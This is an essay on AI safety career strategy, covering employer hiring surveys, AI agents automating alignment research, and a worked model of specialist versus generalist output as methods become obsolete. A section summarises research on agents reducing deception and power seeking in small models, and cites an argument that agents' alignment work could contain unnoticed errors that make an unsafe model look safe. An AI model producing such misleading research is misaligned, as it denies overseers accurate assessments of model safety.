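The AI companies had long lists of experiments they wanted someone to run. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's ideas, so they needed people to test those ideas more than they needed a second Connector. Once an organisation approached 20 staff, it usually needed someone to manage them. Universities also wanted Iterators most, but they valued Connectors more than companies and small organisations did.

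Asking existing organisations whom they want to hire probably understates the value of Connectors. One reader compared it to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A team with an agenda has little use for someone who wants to replace that agenda, but the field may still need that person to start another team.

The categories also hid differences between teams. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied that managers were its most important hires at the time, and that its SAE research on Claude 3 Sonnet would have been impossible without research engineers.

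Haimes told Kidd that a friend worried the field was training "paralegals, not lawyers". Kidd replied that Iterators have strong research taste and form new hypotheses, but within an established approach, as he had done as a doctoral student in quantum physics. He added that research team leaders tell him they have more ideas than they can test. But Haimes had met one or two former MATS fellows who had excellent technical skills and did not develop and test hypotheses as rigorously as he wanted. Kidd's reply addresses the worry only if fellowships produce Iterators who fit his description.

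### What employers said in late 2025

MATS did another 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. Technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI did more of the daily work of running experiments. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution over the next two to five years, and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems.

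Research taste was perhaps the most important skill that candidates lacked, and the hardest to teach. MATS's definition includes planning projects of a sensible size and setting priorities without constant guidance. Organisations valued this so much partly because they had few senior researchers to supervise anyone, so they preferred people who could work independently from the start. They relied heavily on recommendations from researchers whose judgement they trusted. Some thought a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether a person could work well without close supervision.

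AI tools seemed to increase the advantage of experience. Interviewees said senior engineers noticed when AI-written code was poorly designed and told the system how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted the code and built on it until someone had to rewrite it. MATS concluded that automation may raise the standard people have to meet.

Some employers still want specialised knowledge that falls outside the three types. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of published evidence on hiring, cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI company jobs listed by 80,000 Hours required information security skills. Depth in that field would be useful whichever interpretability method was popular.

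### How far to trust these interviews

MATS calls its second study a synthesis of impressions, and there were too few interviews to measure demand precisely. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research. Its conclusions about what employers want now are more reliable than the employers' forecasts, because employers know which vacancies are open but have to guess how AI will change them.

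In 2024, the interviewees disagreed about what would be needed in the future. MATS later told a reader that it had not formally checked how well the 2024 report had held up. Its impression was that the three types were still useful, but that AI companies increasingly wanted Iterators with exceptional research taste or some of a Connector's abilities.

The meaning of "Connector" also shifted, from someone who linked theory with experiments in 2024 to someone who creates entirely new approaches to research in the later study. A researcher who reads widely to meet the expected demand could prepare for one kind of job and find that employers want the other. Anyone checking the forecast would need to describe the jobs themselves, for example by counting how many new hires chose their own research agenda.

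### Are non-research generalists the larger gap?

In April 2026, Topaz and colleagues argued that non-research generalists were the hardest people to find. They estimated that research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, while programmes for non-research staff would train about 300. Organisations told them that a non-research vacancy could attract hundreds of applications but zero to five candidates who met the main requirements.

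The difference in fellowship places is weak evidence of a shortage, because the existing workforce has a similar ratio. Topaz and colleagues estimate that the field has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in non-research roles. The small number of suitable applicants is better evidence, but that number depends on what employers count as suitable.

One objection is that employers ask for too much knowledge of AI safety. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most of these jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. A reader who had run an AI safety organisation doubted this, because he thought newcomers could learn to summarise the field's competing views without understanding them well enough to make strategic decisions.

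The same study found that the shortage was uneven. The leader of one small research organisation said it was not among their main problems, because a personal recommendation had recently filled their vacancy. Others had plenty of motivated junior candidates but lacked experienced ones. Kidd saw no lack of qualified people for operations jobs at MATS, which had hired only 2% to 3% of applicants for its recent openings. He thought Amplifiers were harder to find because they need technical experience too.

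Experienced people want to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience described moving into AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. If they are good candidates, better hiring might reduce the shortage more than another training course would.

Topaz and colleagues know the problem well because they have run training programmes and hired people, but their post also advertised a new programme, which took 27 people in summer 2026 (*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*). Their argument gives a researcher who likes managing people a reason to consider doing it full-time.

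### AI agents as alignment researchers

The best evidence on which research skills AI is eroding comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In this study, AI agents reduced ten problems, such as deception, in small models. Five agents, all using Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a survey of earlier research and sharing their results with one another.

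Each problem had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The researchers then combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n results together and takes the nth root. Results of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above 0. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

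For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems, so they had some specialised knowledge. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the research team then implemented.

The agents' best method overtook the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the test of general abilities. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people received $150 an hour.

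The comparison favoured the agents in two ways. They could learn from each result and try again, while the people could not revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per problem, so it was more likely to be high by chance. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct contest. Still, an employer could have agents make those 150 attempts for much less than it would pay a specialist to do so.

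A second experiment is more informative about what human expertise adds. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. However, all the agents could read the published literature, which already contains much of what a specialist knows about familiar problems.

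The agents needed only a narrow range of methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. When Chen and colleagues made agents propose more novel methods, those methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In separate conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

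People had already done an important part of the work by choosing the problems and benchmarks. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their results did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build good measures, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. A researcher who mainly proposes variations on known training methods is therefore more exposed to automation than one who notices a new kind of failure and works out how to measure it.

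Agents may be much less useful for research problems where nobody has a good measure of success. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that agents' work on these problems could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. This could happen even if the agents were trying to help, and could lead a developer to believe that an unsafe model was safe.

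### More papers on fewer topics

AI could also change what a whole field works on. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, using a language model trained to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

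Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by converting each paper into a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and comparing how far samples of papers spread. The spread was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI, apparently because AI users favoured subjects with plenty of data. Papers that cited the same AI study were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people worked on a popular problem without building on one another's results.

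These findings may not apply to alignment, because the study left out computer science and most of its data came from before ChatGPT, when "using AI" often meant analysing data with an older technique. The comparisons also do not prove that AI caused the differences. The narrowing was small, and it describes the field as a whole, so each scientist could become broader even as all of them moved towards the same topics.

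*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI tended to combine existing knowledge in more novel ways, though the benefits depended on how scientists used it. The two studies can both be right, because a paper can combine unusual sources to study a popular problem. For alignment, Hao and colleagues' results suggest that researchers may crowd into problems with ready-made benchmarks, where agents are most productive, and neglect problems that are hard to measure.

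### Two predictions about scarce skills

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 20 for choosing the problem, 60 for doing the work and 20 for checking it. If AI cuts the 60 days of work to 6, the project takes 46 days, and choosing and checking make up 87% of that time. People who expect specialists to gain from AI mostly think checking will be the difficult part, while those who expect generalists to gain tend to emphasise choosing the problem.

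The case for specialists is that AI makes it easy to learn a little about many areas. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (Hayati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 researchers who used ChatGPT for one to two weeks on interdisciplinary projects. They used it mainly to explore unfamiliar areas, where it quickly gave them terms and background, but where they were also least able to tell whether its answers were right. Twelve of the 15 were highly confident in their main field, and only four were in their second.

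An AI tool can now help a newcomer run a standard SAE experiment, but the newcomer may still not notice when the experiment has gone wrong. If this remains true, employers will pay less for the ability to run many methods and more for the ability to recognise when a method's results are unreliable.

The case for generalists is that AI also does much of what specialists do. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) argues that people who can direct language models across several fields and combine their answers will gain the most. It relies partly on research on the Kinect, which made only one kind of specialised work easier, so the prediction is less certain for a tool that helps with nearly everything. Chen and colleagues' agents offer more direct evidence that execution is becoming easy, at least for problems with good benchmarks.

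If choosing problems becomes the scarce skill, generalists still may not be the best at it. In the TASTE study, even experienced researchers barely agreed on which safety proposals were better. If Nanda is right that research taste comes partly from knowing a domain deeply, a person could need years in one area to choose problems well there. The two predictions would then lead to the same advice.

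Under either prediction, the researchers most at risk are those whose main skill is carrying out one standard procedure, without choosing the question or understanding how the result could mislead.

### Learning judgement when AI does the practice

Junior researchers have usually developed judgement by doing the work that AI is taking over. Yams and colleagues say Iterators refine their taste by running many experiments, and Kidd thinks researchers improve mainly by forming and testing more hypotheses.

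*Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) describes how system administrators, who maintain organisations' computer systems, use AI. One estimated that AI could complete 60% to 70% of a task but said that finishing it took expertise. Another used AI to build data dashboards in half a day, a job that usually went to specialised analysts. The study warns that people who use AI this way may miss the practice they need to check its work later. It relies on administrators' own accounts, so it doesn't show how much skill anyone lost.

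Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had 31% fewer junior scientists and 11% fewer established ones. If alignment teams change in the same way, newcomers will have fewer chances to learn from senior colleagues.

AI could also give newcomers more practice. A researcher who once tested five ideas a year might test fifty, and could learn faster by predicting each result before seeing it. They would learn much less by asking an agent for its best method and reading only the final score. It is probably worth the extra time for newcomers to do their first few projects in an area largely by hand, because they will later have to judge the same kind of work when an agent does it.

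### How to test the two predictions

The organisers of an experiment could recruit interpretability specialists and generalists with the same total research experience, and randomly give half of each group access to AI agents. Everyone would work on assigned problems, look for errors the organisers had hidden in finished projects, and propose new projects for agents to carry out.

| What to measure | Result that would favour depth | Result that would favour choosing problems |
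|---|---|---|
| Quality of work on assigned problems | Access to AI widens the specialists' lead | Access to AI narrows the specialists' lead |
| Hidden errors found | Specialists find far more, even when everyone has AI help | With AI help, both groups find nearly all of them |
| Value of the projects they propose | Most proposals turn out about equally useful | A few people's proposals are much more useful, whether or not they are specialists |

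The last measurement is the hardest because a project's value may take years to become clear. The organisers could start with proposals that produce measurable results within months, but these are also the problems where AI needs the least help.

Chen and colleagues' test of human guidance would be quicker to extend. Researchers could give agents a problem without an established benchmark, such as finding a hidden objective the organisers had put into a model, and have either specialists or generalists direct them. If specialists' guidance helped much more than generalists', depth would still add something the agents could not get from published papers.

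MATS could also test the employers' forecasts by returning to the same organisations at the end of 2027 and counting how many people they had hired to set new agendas, run experiments or check AI systems' work. The counts would not show whether those people improved the research.

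## A worked comparison of the three profiles

Nobody has run experiments like these yet, but simple arithmetic can show what the choice between the three profiles depends on. The model below estimates how much a specialist, a T-shaped researcher and a generalist would each produce on average over a long career in which methods keep becoming obsolete. It is only an illustration, and all its inputs are guesses.

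### How the model works

Suppose methods become obsolete at a constant rate of λ per year. A method then lasts 1/λ years on average, or four years if λ is 0.25. While the method lasts, the researcher produces p a year, on a scale where a specialist at full strength produces 1. When it becomes obsolete, the researcher spends r years learning a replacement and produces only s a year during that time. The cycle then repeats with the new method.

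One full cycle takes 1/λ + r years on average, and the researcher produces p/λ + rs in that time. Dividing the output by the time, then multiplying the top and bottom by λ, gives

average output = (p + λrs) ÷ (1 + λr)

| | Output while the method lasts (p) | Output while relearning (s) | Years of relearning (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| T-shaped researcher | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
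| Generalist | 0.8 | 0.8 | None |

The T-shaped researcher produces a little less than the specialist because they spend time maintaining side areas, but they relearn twice as fast and lose less output while relearning. The generalist never works at a specialist's level, but can continue with other methods when one falls out of use.

### Who comes out ahead

| Average life of a method | Specialist | T-shaped researcher | Generalist |
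|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | **0.97** | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 4 years | 0.86 | **0.91** | 0.80 |
| 1 year | 0.70 | **0.84** | 0.80 |

When methods last four years, the specialist spends 1.5 years out of every 5.5 relearning, or 27% of the time. The T-shaped researcher spends 16%, and the time saved more than makes up for the output lost to side areas.

To find where the lead changes hands, write L for the average life of a method, so that L = 1/λ. The specialist and the T-shaped researcher are level when

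(L + 0.75) ÷ (L + 1.5) = (0.95L + 0.525) ÷ (L + 0.75)

This simplifies to L² − 9L − 4.5 = 0, and the positive solution is about 9.5 years. The T-shaped researcher and the generalist are level when

(0.95L + 0.525) ÷ (L + 0.75) = 0.8

which gives L = 0.5. So the specialist leads if methods last more than about 9.5 years on average, the T-shaped researcher leads between 9.5 years and six months, and the generalist leads below that. An average life of 9.5 years means that a method has about a 10% chance of ending in any given year.

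If methods last anywhere from 6 to 20 years, the specialist and the T-shaped researcher are within 0.03 of each other, so a researcher could reasonably choose between them on other grounds, such as which way of working they enjoy more.

Biologists have studied a similar trade-off. Baronchelli, Chater and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution in a changing environment*, modelled a population in which specialists reproduce fastest but become badly adapted when their surroundings change, while generalists reproduce more slowly and are unaffected. In the simplest version, with few harmful mutations, generalists take over when

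rate of change > (specialists' fitness − generalists' fitness) ÷ generalists' fitness

With fitnesses of 1 and 0.8, the threshold would be 0.25 on the model's own timescale. In both models, specialists therefore do better when change is slow and generalists do better when it is fast, even though specialists in Baronchelli and colleagues' model cannot relearn. That model has no equivalent of a T-shaped researcher, and it supports only the general logic, not the numbers used here.

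### Testing the assumptions

The table shows which profile has the highest average output when some of the inputs change.

| Change to the inputs | Specialist leads | T-shaped researcher leads | Generalist leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Above 9.5 years | 6 months to 9.5 years | Below 6 months |
| T-shaped researcher takes 1.5 years to relearn | Above 6 years | 1 to 6 years | Below 1 year |
| T-shaped researcher produces 0.5 while relearning | Above 6 years | 1.5 to 6 years | Below 1.5 years |
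| Both of these changes | Above 2.25 years | Never | Below 2.25 years |
| T-shaped researcher produces 0.8 while the method lasts | Above 2.25 years | Never | Below 2.25 years |
| Generalist produces 0.6 | Above 9.5 years | Below 9.5 years | Never |
| Generalist produces 0.9 | Above 9.5 years | 3 to 9.5 years | Below 3 years |

The T-shaped researcher has an advantage only if they relearn faster than the specialist or produce more while relearning. Otherwise, both go through the same cycle, but the T-shaped researcher produces less while each method lasts.

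The fifth row is the most worrying for anyone who favours a T-shape. If output is proportional to time, spending one day a week on side areas should give a p of 0.8. The original value of 0.95 is right only if the side areas make up for most of the lost output, for instance by supplying ideas that improve the main work. Even with p at 0.9, the specialist would lead whenever methods last more than about 4.3 years.

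A generalist who produces 0.6 never beats the T-shaped researcher, who produces 0.7 even in the worst stretches. The generalist would have to produce more than 0.7 to lead at even one speed of change.

### How long methods last

The best data on λ concern tools. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked scientists' use of 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. An AI classifier separated papers that used a model from papers that only mentioned it. Use peaked about 4.0 years after release for models from 2019, but only 1.5 years after release for models from 2023. With each later release year, use stayed above half its peak for 23% less time.

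The data ended in 2025, and Trišović left out models whose use was still rising, so recent models were included only if their use had peaked early. That could make their lives look too short, but the trend weakened only slightly when she required models to have been available for longer.

A specialist need not lose much when a tool is short-lived, because a new tool is usually quick to learn. If a language model stays useful for 1.5 years and its replacement takes two weeks to learn, the specialist's average output is still 0.99. The results depend on how long relearning takes relative to how long the skill lasts, so combining a tool's short life with a method's long relearning time would exaggerate the loss.

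The trend also casts doubt on whether λ stays constant. If method lifetimes also shrank by 23% a year, an average of ten years would fall to 3.5 in four years. A newcomer who had correctly chosen to specialise would soon be better off with a T-shaped profile.

Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Espresso*, found even faster turnover in what AI researchers pay attention to. They analysed about 13,400 papers that Hugging Face users picked out between May 2023 and April 2026. RLHF appeared in about 25% of the reinforcement learning papers in mid-2024, and the newer algorithm GRPO appeared in about 65% by early 2025. The median topic took eight months to reach its largest share of papers and lost half of that share within a month.

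A half-life of one month would mean an average life of about six weeks, which would put the generalist well ahead. But a topic needed only 15 papers to be included, so its best month may have depended on a handful of papers, and a sharp fall afterwards would be unsurprising. Research attention is also different from usefulness, since AI companies kept using RLHF after researchers had moved on to newer topics. And Du and colleagues classed mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, as a stable topic.

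*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, is the closest thing to a count for alignment. It sorts the field's work into dozens of research agendas and lists inactive ones in a "graveyard", but it doesn't give the rate at which agendas end. Someone could estimate that rate by checking how many of one year's active agendas were inactive the next year. If 7 out of 70 had stopped, the average life would be about 9.5 years, the point at which the specialist and the T-shaped researcher do equally well.

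Such a count would need a clear definition of when an agenda has ended. The survey lists 44 outputs from November 2024 to November 2025 on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs. That is more than for any other interpretability agenda, even though Google DeepMind's team gave basic SAE research a lower priority in the same period. An agenda is also broader than a method and should last longer.

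### What relearning costs

The value of s depends heavily on what counts as output. For earnings, the 20% fall in hours that Horton and Tambe estimated for a pure Flash specialist suggests an s of 0.8. For highly cited papers, Hill and colleagues' hit rates for the largest and smallest pivots suggest about 0.3 (2.2% ÷ 7.4%). Neither study was designed to measure s, so both values are rough.

These two values lead to different advice. If both the specialist and the T-shaped researcher produce 0.8 while relearning, the specialist leads whenever methods last more than 18 months, but if both produce 0.3, only when methods last more than nine years. Someone who mainly wants steady paid work may therefore have less reason to maintain side areas than someone who wants to keep writing influential papers.

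Another study, *Become a better you* (Yu, Szymanski and Jia, 2021), suggests that moving need not slow researchers down at all. It compared how long 14,726 physicists, each with at least 16 papers, took to publish two sets of eight papers at different points in their careers. Those who had changed topics more were no more or less likely to have sped up. If s were as high as p, relearning would cause no loss and the specialist would always lead. But the study leaves out people whose moves failed, and most large changes of direction seem to have happened gradually, whereas in the model a method ends suddenly.

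The only evidence about s from within alignment is testimony. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team reported that interpretability researchers' skills, tools and tastes transfer well to important problems outside the field's traditional work. This suggests a high s, at least for experienced people who move together and keep their jobs.

The relearning time, r, is mostly guesswork. Software developers often reach a steady pace on a new project within a few months, or up to a year on a large one, but can keep taking on harder tasks for years afterwards. Learning to do original research with a new method could take longer. No study supports the values for the T-shaped researcher, including the assumption that side areas halve relearning time.

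The generalist's constant 0.8 has the least support. Reducing it by a third, roughly the gap that Teodoridis and colleagues found between generalist mathematicians in faster and slower fields, gives about 0.53, which is too low for the generalist ever to beat the T-shaped researcher. However, the Soviet results added to existing methods, and the model covers only changes that replace them.

### What the model leaves out

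The formula gives a long-run average, but a researcher may see only a few methods end in a whole career. If methods last four years on average and end at a constant rate, 22% end within a year and 37% are still in use after four. Two equally good specialists could have very different starts through luck alone. The model also assumes that everyone gets back to full output, but someone whose output halves just before a grant comes up for renewal may have to leave the field.

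Average output is a poor guide if a few discoveries account for most of what research achieves. Suppose only someone working at a full specialist's level can make such a discovery. If methods last four years, the specialist would be at that level 73% of the time, and the other two would never reach it. But if the biggest discoveries come from combining distant ideas, the model undervalues breadth instead.

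A team can hire someone who already knows the new method, so it may relearn much faster than any of its members. Mathematicians seem to have responded to the Soviet results partly by working together more. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) found that after 1990 team sizes grew more in the subfields where Soviet research had been strong. A team can therefore supply some of the breadth that a T-shaped researcher has to maintain alone, though this doesn't help a specialist whom the team replaces.

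**Choosing when to leave.** In the model, researchers use a method until it ends before they start learning another. Real people often move sooner. Flash developers did, and *Cognitive Mobility* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) found that American mathematicians moved between research topics substantially in response to the arrival of Soviet émigrés. If the specialist noticed the warning signs and did half of the relearning in advance without losing output, they would lead whenever methods last more than three years, instead of 9.5. The same threshold would apply to a successive specialist who had become twice as fast at learning new methods.

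Researchers can also partly control λ by choosing what to specialise in. With the original inputs, a specialist in a problem that stays important for 20 years on average produces 0.97, while a T-shaped researcher whose main skill is a method that lasts four years produces 0.91.
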